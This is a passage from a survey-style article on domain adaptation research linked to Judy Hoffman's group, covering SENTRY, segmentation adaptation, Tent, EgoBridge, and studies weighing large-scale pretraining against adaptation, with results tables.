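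Hoffman's November 2024 CV lists eight more PhD students. George Stoica is first author of *ZipIt!*, a paper on merging trained models without further training. Simar Kareer moved from video segmentation to robotics, and Fiona Ryan, whom Hoffman advises with Jim Rehg, works on recognising where people are looking. When Hoffman announced her move to UC Irvine, she invited new PhD students and a postdoc to apply but did not name any current students who would move with her.

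### From aligning everything to choosing what to trust

In 2018 Hoffman gave eleven seminars titled "Adaptive Adversarial Learning for a Diverse Visual World". By 2021 her seminar title was "Selective Domain Adaptation". The earlier methods DDC, ADDA and CyCADA align the whole target domain with the source, which causes errors when class proportions differ. Her group's newer methods first select the target images that are safe to learn from.

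The main example is Prabhu, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *SENTRY*, which appeared at a conference in 2021. They started from a common form of self-training, which lowers the entropy of each prediction on the target images,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c ,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when every class has an equal share. Lowering it makes the model more confident whether or not it is right, so early mistakes become entrenched. SENTRY therefore tests each target image before learning from it. After ordinary training on the source labels, it repeats three steps:

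1. The model labels a target image and three copies of it, each altered by a few random changes that should not affect what the image shows.
2. If most of the copies get the same label as the original, the image counts as consistent.
3. For a consistent image, training lowers the entropy of the prediction on a copy that agreed. For an inconsistent one, it raises the entropy on a copy that disagreed, which makes the model less sure of itself.

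Prabhu and colleagues preferred agreement to the model's confidence because confidence becomes unreliable under distribution shift. To deal with uneven class sizes, they drew training batches in which each class appeared about equally often, using predicted labels for the target data. They also added a loss that rewards varied predictions.

The table gives accuracy in percent. "Best earlier method" is the strongest competitor in each row. The last row comes from a separate experiment with increasingly uneven classes among the unlabelled target images.

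| Shift | Source-only | DANN | Best earlier method | SENTRY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, 12 shifts | 66.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 81.4 |
| OfficeHome, class frequencies reversed, 6 shifts | 54.4 | 56.9 | 61.7 | 65.3 |
| OfficeHome, standard, 12 shifts | 46.1 | 57.6 | 69.5 | 72.2 |
| VisDA, rendered to real objects | 41.0 | not reported | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| SVHN to MNIST, largest class 100 times the smallest | 68.1 | 60.6 | 70.0 | 85.6 |

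SENTRY had the best result on 27 of the 31 shifts in the first four rows. The last row tests label shift most directly. With balanced classes, DANN scored 68.0% and SENTRY scored 92.9%. At the most severe imbalance, both scores fell by about seven points, leaving DANN well below the source-only model and SENTRY well above it.

Choosing which images to trust accounts for a large part of the gain. When Prabhu and colleagues lowered entropy on every target image, accuracy fell by 10.7 and 11.9 points on the two shifts they examined. But the altered copies also act as extra training data. When they used milder alterations for the consistency test and trained only on the original images, SENTRY's lead over the next best method shrank from almost 7 points on each shift to 0.3 and 2.6. They concluded, fairly, that the gains are not simply due to stronger augmentation, but augmentation still supplied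 much of the lead.

The consistency test also leaves a lot of room for improvement. On the shift from clip art to sketches, it was correct about 75–80% of the time. Using the true target labels to choose images would have raised accuracy from 79.5% to 86.3% on that shift and from 56.8% to 80.1% on the other. A model can pass the test by giving every copy the same wrong label. The group's geographic study later found little benefit from SENTRY.

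Prabhu, Hoffman and two master's students then built a version for vision transformers, called PACMAC, which hides parts of the image instead of altering it. In Georgia Tech's *New System for Image Object Recognition Modernizes How Computers Learn Independently* (2022), Hoffman said the machine has to separate images with minor changes from those where "major changes" make automatic adaptation riskier. She had described her award project to Georgia Tech in similar terms, as finding "landmark pieces" of a new scene that match something familiar and using them to guide learning about the rest.

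Chattopadhyay's *AUGCAL* (2024) trains models on altered synthetic images to improve their calibration on real ones. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, for example, are right. Prabhu's *LANCE* (2023) uses language to guide the generation of altered test images, so that developers can see which changes disrupt a model's predictions. It can test many more kinds of change than a fixed benchmark contains, although a generated change may differ from what a camera would record.

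### Street scenes: the task outlasted the method

The clearest case of outsiders taking up Hoffman's work begins with an unrefereed preprint, *FCNs in the Wild* (Hoffman, Wang and colleagues, 2016). Released a year before CyCADA, it proposed the first domain adaptation method for semantic segmentation. Earlier adversarial methods treated each image as one example for the discriminator. A street scene contains too many different things for that, so Hoffman and colleagues had the discriminator classify each location in the network's final feature map separately.

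They also transferred the layout of the scenes. They measured how much of a labelled source image each class usually fills, such as a large area for roads and a small one for street signs, and pushed predictions on target images towards the same range. From GTA5 to Cityscapes, the discriminator raised mIoU from 21.1 to 25.5, and the layout constraint raised it to 27.1. Between different cities within Cityscapes, where the shift is much smaller, the two together raised it from 64.0 to 67.8. The constraint assumes that classes take up similar amounts of space in both domains, so it is vulnerable to a form of label shift.

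Hoffman's influence is documented in *Learning to Adapt Structured Output Space for Semantic Segmentation* (2018), in which Tsai, Hung and colleagues credited Hoffman and colleagues with introducing the task. They worked at NEC Laboratories America and UC Merced, outside the Berkeley group. They kept the adversarial approach and the GTA5-to-Cityscapes test but changed one part of the method, applying the discriminator to the predicted label maps instead of the features. They reasoned that streets in two domains can look very different and still share a layout. With the same ResNet-101 network throughout, mIoU was 36.6 without adaptation, 39.3 with feature alignment and 41.4 with output alignment. Adding a second discriminator at an earlier layer raised it to 42.4. Adaptation still hurt some rare classes, such as bicycles, whose score fell from 36.0 to 28.1 in the final version.

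Later researchers kept the task but mostly changed the method. Kareer, Vijaykumar and colleagues (2024) report in *We're Not Using Videos Effectively* that performance on GTA5 to Cityscapes has improved by more than 45 points since 2016. The leading method they tested, HRDA+MIC, came from another group and uses self-training and a newer backbone, without a discriminator.

Kareer and colleagues compared HRDA+MIC, which processes one frame at a time, with adaptation methods designed for video. Driving data usually comes as video, and several groups had built methods that compare consecutive frames, reasoning that an object keeps its class from one frame to the next. These groups used their own benchmarks. The strongest of their methods, from *Domain Adaptive Video Semantic Segmentation via Cross-Domain Moving Object Mixing* (2022), scored 53.8 and 56.3 mIoU on the two standard ones and beat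 eight image methods, but the newest image methods were not among them. With the network and training data matched, HRDA+MIC beat the best video methods by 14.5 and 19.0 points.

The largest cause was image resolution. HRDA combines high- and low-resolution crops so that a network can train on full-resolution images without running out of memory. Kareer and colleagues then added the video techniques to HRDA, including a discriminator that applies ADDA's loss to pairs of frames. Some techniques improved results on individual shifts by up to 4.6 points, but no combination gave a significant gain across all four shifts they tried. As with the re-tests of image classification, much of the apparent progress had depended on the choice of baselines.

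### Tent and adaptation during use

Dequan Wang, second author of *FCNs in the Wild*, later worked with Evan Shelhamer and colleagues on how a model can adapt once it is in use and its source data is no longer available, perhaps because of privacy or cost. In *Tent* (2020), they called this setting fully test-time adaptation. The model has only its own parameters and the unlabelled images arriving at that moment.

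Tent changes very little of the network. Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale each feature $x$ to

$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta .$$

Tent recalculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from each new batch of target images. It then adjusts the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ to lower the average entropy of the predictions. $\gamma$ and $\beta$ make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. When Wang and colleagues updated all the parameters instead, the model never improved on the unadapted one.

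On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and other damage, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recalculating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ alone. From SVHN to MNIST, Tent cut the error from 18.2% to 10.0% in one pass over the target images, while gradient reversal, which also used the source data, reached 15.0%. From MNIST to SVHN, however, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. It also gave no improvement on two test sets of new images that other researchers had collected for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the shift is natural and its cause unknown.

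The papers show that Tent shares people and a problem with Hoffman's work, but they don't show that its method came from hers. Wang had worked with her on street scenes and on the VisDA benchmark, which Tent uses as one of its tests. Wang and colleagues thanked Eric Tzeng for discussions, and they cited ADDA and the 2015 domain confusion paper as examples of the setting they were moving away from. They did not cite any paper with Hoffman as first author, and they traced entropy minimization to earlier work on semi-supervised learning.

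*Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey, credits Tent with introducing fully test-time adaptation and inspiring many later methods. One of them, EATA, updates the model only on images with low-entropy predictions, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023). This resembles SENTRY's selectiveness, but the idea could easily have arisen independently, since learning from bad predictions is an obvious weakness of any such method.

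### Robots that learn from human video

Hoffman's more recent work on robots returns to alignment. Collecting robot demonstrations is slow because a person has to operate the machine by remote control. Recording people with camera glasses is much easier, but human hands look and move differently from robot arms. In *EgoBridge* (2025), Punamiya, Patel and colleagues treated this difference as a domain adaptation problem. Kareer, Hoffman and Danfei Xu of Georgia Tech jointly advised the project.

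Punamiya and colleagues cited ADDA as an example of methods that align whole distributions and can lose the details a robot needs in order to act. EgoBridge instead aligns observations together with the movements that accompany them. In each training batch, it compares human and robot movements using dynamic time warping, a distance that allows one sequence to run faster than the other. This matters because people can be two to three times faster than a remotely operated robot. For each robot example $j$, it finds the human example $i^*(j)$ with the most similar movement, and sets the cost of matching human example $i$ to robot example $j$ at

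$$\tilde C_{ij} = \begin{cases} \lambda\, \lVert f(o_i^H) - f(o_j^R)\rVert^2 & \text{if } i = i^*(j) \\ \lVert f(o_i^H) - f(o_j^R)\rVert^2 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ turns the observations $o$ into features and $\lambda$ is a small number. Optimal transport, a method for pairing two distributions at the lowest total cost, then favours pairs with similar movements. Training lowers this total cost along with the ordinary error in imitating the demonstrated movements.

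EgoBridge addresses an easier problem than ADDA did, because both of its domains have labels in the form of recorded movements. It can use these labels to avoid matching the wrong behaviours, an error equivalent to swapping classes in unsupervised alignment.

The table gives success rates in percent on real robots. The "new" conditions appeared only in the human recordings. EgoMimic is an earlier method by Kareer, Hoffman, Xu and others that masks out visual differences between hand and robot.

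| Method | Scooping coffee, familiar | Scooping coffee, new target and scene | Drawers, familiar | Drawers, new positions | Folding laundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot data only | 33 | 7 | 19 | 0 | 28 |
| Both kinds of data, no alignment | 53 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 33 |
| EgoMimic | 60 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 33 |
| EgoBridge | 67 | 27 | 47 | 33 | 72 |
| Number of trials | 15 | 15 | 36 | 12 | 18 |

The headline gain of 44 points is EgoBridge's lead over the weakest baselines on laundry; its lead over the best ones is 39 points. There were few trials, so EgoBridge's lead over EgoMimic on familiar coffee scooping comes from one additional success, and its 33% on new drawer positions is four successes out of twelve. Still, EgoBridge came first in every column, and its gains on laundry and familiar drawers are large.

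Punamiya and colleagues also tried optimal transport on the features without considering movements. This reached 33% on familiar drawers and 17% on new positions, compared with 22% and 0% without alignment. Aligning whole distributions seems to have helped here, though matching by movement helped more.

Three months later, Kareer, Hoffman and Xu were among the co-authors of a study that used no alignment loss. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch et al., 2025) studied $\pi_{0.5}$, a large model from Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The researchers put human and robot movements into a roughly common format, mixed the two kinds of data equally and trained on both in the same way. In tests of situations that only the human data covered, success at tidying a spice rack rose from 32%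 to 71%, and accuracy at sorting eggs by colour rose from 57% to 78%.

These gains depended on the model's pretraining. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with versions pretrained on different amounts of robot data. Adding human data did not help versions pretrained on no robot data or on a quarter of the full variety of scenes and tasks, but it did help those pretrained on three quarters or more, and data from other types of robot increased the benefit. Plots of the model's internal features showed human and robot examples in separate clusters after little pretraining. After a lot of pretraining, the clusters overlapped without the special loss that DDC and ADDA needed to enforce overlap.

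Neither study tested whether EgoBridge's loss would still help a heavily pretrained model. Their results are compatible. EgoBridge trained a separate policy for each task on at most a few hours of robot data, and Kareer and colleagues also found that simply mixing in human data fails when pretraining is limited. A laboratory without access to a large pretrained robot model may therefore still have good reason to align its data explicitly.

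## Large-scale pretraining as an alternative to adaptation

With enough pretraining, the features of human and robot examples overlapped without any alignment loss. The same may be true of ordinary image recognition. Some researchers have argued that a better pretrained backbone helps more with distribution shift than any adaptation method. Hoffman and her co-authors published evidence for this claim before DDC, and later some of the evidence that limits it.

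### ImageNet features and DDC

In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) reused the internal activations of a deep network trained to recognise objects as features for other tasks, including recognising scenes, telling apart similar categories and coping with a change of domain. Hoffman, Tzeng and Darrell were among the co-authors. The group released the network's parameters, so other researchers could start from the same features.

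The DDC paper by Tzeng and colleagues lists DeCAF beside adaptation methods that did not use ImageNet. The table gives percent accuracy on two Office transfers without target labels. DaNN, a different method from DANN, applies an MMD penalty as DDC does, but to a two-layer network.

| System | Amazon to webcam | Digital SLR to webcam |
|---|---|---|
| DLID (adaptation, no ImageNet) | 26.1 | 68.9 |
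| DaNN (adaptation, no ImageNet) | 35.0 | 70.5 |
| DeCAF features, no adaptation | 52.2 | 91.5 |
| DDC (ImageNet network and adaptation) | 59.4 | 92.5 |

On the harder transfer, the unadapted DeCAF features beat DLID by 26 points and DaNN by 17, and DDC added another 7. On the easier transfer, DDC added one point. The systems differ in depth, classifier and training, so these gaps give only a rough idea of how much each ingredient contributed. Still, pretraining probably contributed more than the MMD penalty. DDC started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so it built on pretraining rather than offering an alternative to it.

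### Strong backbones with and without adaptation

Eight years later, DDC co-author Kate Saenko helped to test the claim directly in *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The team observed that most adaptation papers still used ResNet, an older convolutional network, pretrained on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet-1K. They fine-tuned newer backbones on a single labelled source domain and tested them on other domains without adaptation. The backbones included ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, and several vision transformers. Some were pretrained on ImageNet-22K, which has 14.1 million images, or on captioned images.

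On OfficeHome, with photographs as the source, the largest ConvNeXt averaged 83.5% accuracy, compared with 72.8% for the best earlier adaptation method, which used a ResNet-50. On DomainNet, a transformer pretrained partly on captioned web images reached 50.3%. The best earlier result, from a method trained on several labelled source domains, was 5.5 points lower.

More pretraining data contributed most to the OfficeHome gain, but the models also differed in architecture and size. The largest ConvNeXt has 348 million parameters, while ResNet-50 has 23 million. In the paper's results without adaptation, ResNet-50 averaged 64.1%, and a mid-sized ConvNeXt pretrained on the same ImageNet-1K images averaged 70.3%. Pretraining that ConvNeXt on ImageNet-22K raised the average to 79.8%, and using the largest version raised it to 83.5%.

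The comparison also somewhat favours the new backbones. Kim and colleagues copied the adaptation scores from earlier papers, in which the source-only ResNet-50 averaged about 52% on these transfers, 12 points lower than in their own experiments. The older adaptation methods might also have scored higher with the newer training procedure.

They then applied five adaptation methods to the strong backbones. The table shows accuracy in percent for the largest ConvNeXt. CUB covers bird species, with photographs as the source and paintings as the target. iWildCam contains wildlife photographs from cameras in different places. CDAN is an adversarial method whose discriminator uses the class predictions as well as the features.

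| Method | Year | OfficeHome | CUB | iWildCam | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | – | 83.5 | 71.9 | 81.5 | 45.3 |
| DANN | 2016 | 86.7 | 80.4 | 66.2 | 48.8 |
| CDAN | 2018 | 89.5 | 83.7 | 82.5 | 51.2 |
| AFN | 2019 | 85.5 | 77.7 | 79.7 | 46.7 |
| MDD | 2019 | 86.4 | 78.8 | 82.5 | 42.8 |
| MCC | 2020 | 88.9 | 78.8 | 79.8 | 45.6 |

Adaptation still helped on some benchmarks even with better pretraining. CDAN added about 6 points on OfficeHome and DomainNet and 12 on the bird paintings, where the main change is in the style of the images. On the wildlife photographs, where the location changes, CDAN gained only one point and DANN lost 15.

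CDAN also did at least as well as the three newer methods on every benchmark, although MCC had beaten it when both used a ResNet backbone. So some of the field's apparent progress may have come from fitting methods to one backbone.

Kim and colleagues reported that every adaptation method lowered accuracy on one OfficeHome transfer, from photographs to clip art. This appears to be an error in a table, where the source-only scores for art and clip art are swapped compared with the rest of the paper. With the columns corrected, the largest ConvNeXt scores 74.0% on clip art without adaptation and between 77.6% and 84.6% with it, so every method helped.

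Strong pretraining also seems to make tuning easier. With small backbones, accuracy on held-out source images predicted target accuracy poorly on the bird and wildlife shifts, and Kim and colleagues had to use target labels to choose the optimizer and learning rate. The two accuracies were more closely related for large backbones pretrained on ImageNet-22K. For CDAN and MCC, the settings that worked best on a small network also worked best on a large one, though the team checked this on only one transfer.

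A likely reason for these results is that pretraining already partly aligns features from different domains. In plots of features before any fine-tuning, photographs and clip art formed separate groups for ResNet-50 but overlapped for the largest ConvNeXt.

### More pretraining data is not always better

Hoffman co-wrote two studies in 2023 that compare kinds of pretraining. The larger, *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023), covers more than 1,500 training runs, and Prabhu and Chattopadhyay are also co-authors. One of its tests used VisDA, where models learn 12 kinds of object from about 152,000 computer-rendered images and then must recognise them in real photographs. No model was adapted to the photographs.

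| Backbone | Pretraining | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 22.1 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K, labelled | 47.8 |
| ViT-Base | ImageNet-1K, labelled | 63.6 |
| ViT-Base | CLIP, about 2.3 billion captioned images | 46.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | ImageNet-1K, labelled | 71.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | ImageNet-21K, labelled | 75.0 |

Here the choice of network mattered more than the amount of pretraining data. ConvNeXt-Base beat ResNet-50 by 23 points when both were pretrained on the same images, and pretraining on ImageNet-22K (also called ImageNet-21K), which has about eleven times as many images, added only 4 more. The best backbone came close to SENTRY, which had reached 76.7% on the same shift by adapting an older network to the real photographs. This comparison is only approximate because the two papers trained their models differently.

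CLIP, which learns by matching images to their captions, did worse on VisDA than ordinary ImageNet training of the same transformer, despite training on far more data. Goldblum and colleagues fine-tuned each VisDA model with a single learning rate, which may have suited some backbones better than others. CLIP did well in most of their other tests, so its low score on VisDA doesn't mean its features are generally poor.

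They also trained models to find cars in video-game street scenes and tested them on Cityscapes photographs. They measured average precision, counting a detection as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least half. ConvNeXt-Base scored 25.5 without pretraining and 55.5 with ImageNet-1K pretraining, but only 52.4 with the larger ImageNet-21K. ResNet-50 improved from 46.5 to 52.4 when its pretrained backbone stayed frozen, probably because fine-tuning on game images had damaged features that were useful for real ones.

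In the second study, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) from Hoffman's group tested which pretraining works best with only thousands or tens of thousands of labelled source images. They froze each backbone, trained a classifier on its features and tested it on shifted data. The backbones below are all transformers of the same size. Except in the first row, each score is an average over three amounts of labelled data. "Zero-shot" CLIP has no training on the task and picks the class whose written name best fits the image.

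| Pretraining | ImageNet variants, including sketches | Wildlife cameras, new locations | Tumour slides, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 57.4 | 16.8 | 51.6 |
| CLIP | 27.5 | 19.1 | 77.3 |
| ImageNet-21K, labelled | not tested | 16.9 | 81.1 |
| ImageNet-1K, labelled | not tested | 18.6 | 83.2 |
| DINO, ImageNet-1K without labels | 22.0 | 19.8 | 84.3 |

CLIP was far ahead on the ImageNet variants, where using it without further training worked better than training a classifier on a few images per class. On tumour slides, which had two classes, zero-shot CLIP performed close to chance. Even with a trained classifier, it scored 7 points below DINO, which was pretrained on a small fraction of the number of images. The differences on wildlife images were small.

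Singh and colleagues also tested several ways of fine-tuning models for robustness. Only WiSE-FT, applied to CLIP, brought significant gains on all three datasets across most amounts of data. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, but on the tumour slides they used only the fine-tuned model's weights, so averaging cannot explain the gain there.

### Has the model already seen the target domain?

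Models pretrained on web-scale data may do well on sketches and clip art because the web is full of such images. If so, a benchmark that uses them as the target domain does not measure how well the models handle unfamiliar images. Captions make this problem worse, because a captioned drawing of a dog is close to a labelled target example, which unsupervised adaptation methods never get.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested this by controlling CLIP's training data. They labelled thousands of images as natural or as "renditions", such as drawings, paintings and graphics, and trained classifiers to separate the two. They estimated that renditions made up between 8% and 14% of a collection of about 200 million web images, but roughly 1% or less of ImageNet-1K.

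They then trained CLIP from scratch on sets of 57 million images that differed in their share of renditions. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training images | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random web sample | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

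Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on them by more than half but did not lower accuracy on natural images. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so more natural images did not make up for the missing renditions. They still helped a little, because models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

This objection applies to the 5.5-point gain on DomainNet because the best-performing backbone was pretrained on captioned web images, and DomainNet's targets include clip art and sketches. It applies less to the 6-point gain on OfficeHome, which came from a newer network pretrained only on ImageNet-1K. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that web-scale training gives an illusion of generalization.

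An engineer who needs to classify sketches has little reason to care whether the backbone generalized or had seen sketches before, but the difference matters when web data covers the target poorly, as with slides from a particular hospital.

Saenko is also a senior author of a study that qualifies the objection. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, looked up the most similar pretraining image for each test image. This similarity predicted only weakly whether a fine-tuned model would classify the test image correctly. A much better predictor was how well the pretrained model already matched the image $I$ to its written label $T$, measured before fine-tuning as

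$$s(I,T)=\frac{\langle f_I(I),\, f_T(T)\rangle}{\lVert f_I(I)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(T)\rVert},$$

where $f_I$ and $f_T$ turn images and text into feature vectors. The paper calls this "alignment", but it concerns images and words, not source and target domains. Having similar images in the pretraining data is therefore not enough. The model also has to have learned what they show.

Teterwak and colleagues used this score to split five domain generalization benchmarks, after removing images with very low scores, which were often mislabelled. The best single method, CLIPood, was 84.7% accurate on well-matched images and 57.1% on poorly matched ones. An oracle trained on labelled images from every domain, including the target, scored 91.0% and 75.8%. Poorly matched images are harder even with target labels, often because the object is small or the scene is crowded. But CLIPood also trails the oracle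 by more on these images, by 19 points rather than 6.

Wildlife photographs account for much of that gap. On the full wildlife benchmark, CLIPood reached 58.5% and the oracle 92.4%. Without this benchmark, the average gap is still larger on poorly matched images (about 8 points) than on well-matched ones (less than half a point). On most of these benchmarks, pretraining and careful fine-tuning already give nearly all the accuracy on well-matched images that target labels could provide.

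### Adapting foundation models

Researchers now often apply adaptation methods to foundation models, which are large pretrained models meant for many uses. On GTA5 to Cityscapes, *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (2026) lists a source-only score of 37.1 mIoU for an older network, and 45.5 and 46.5 for two adaptation methods from 2019, a gain of 8 to 9 points. Later self-training methods such as MIC scored far higher without a foundation model, though they also used newer backbones.

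Englert, Piva and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Benefits of Vision Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, put a foundation model inside an adaptation method. With models of equal size, this ran 8.4 times faster than the previous best method and raised mIoU by 1.2 points on the target domain and by 6.1 points on data from outside both the source and target domains. A foundation model with 3.6 times as many parameters raised the gains to 3.1 and 10.3 points. The gains were larger on data the method had not adapted to, where broad pretraining should help most.

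The newest gains from adaptation techniques are small. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) extends MIC by pulling its pixel features towards typical examples of each class, computed with DINOv3, a recent foundation model. This raises mIoU on Cityscapes by 1.3 points when adapting from GTA5 and by 1.4 when adapting from SYNTHIA, another set of rendered streets. The classes that improve notably include trains and bicycles, on which CyCADA had made little or no progress.

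*ICM* (2026) adapts from Cityscapes to ACDC, a dataset of street scenes in adverse conditions such as fog and snow. Replacing MIC's backbone with DINOv3 produced a much stronger baseline, and the paper's new adaptation method scored more than 1.9 points above previous approaches.

These 2026 gains are measured against other adaptation methods, so they don't show how much adaptation adds to a foundation model trained only on source labels. *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (2025) examines this question for adaptation from synthetic to real images. It reports that adapted foundation models generalize almost as well as models trained on target labels, but that their advantage over source-only fine-tuning needs further investigation. If a source-only model also performs nearly as well as one trained on target labels, the adapted model's performance is weak evidence for adaptation.
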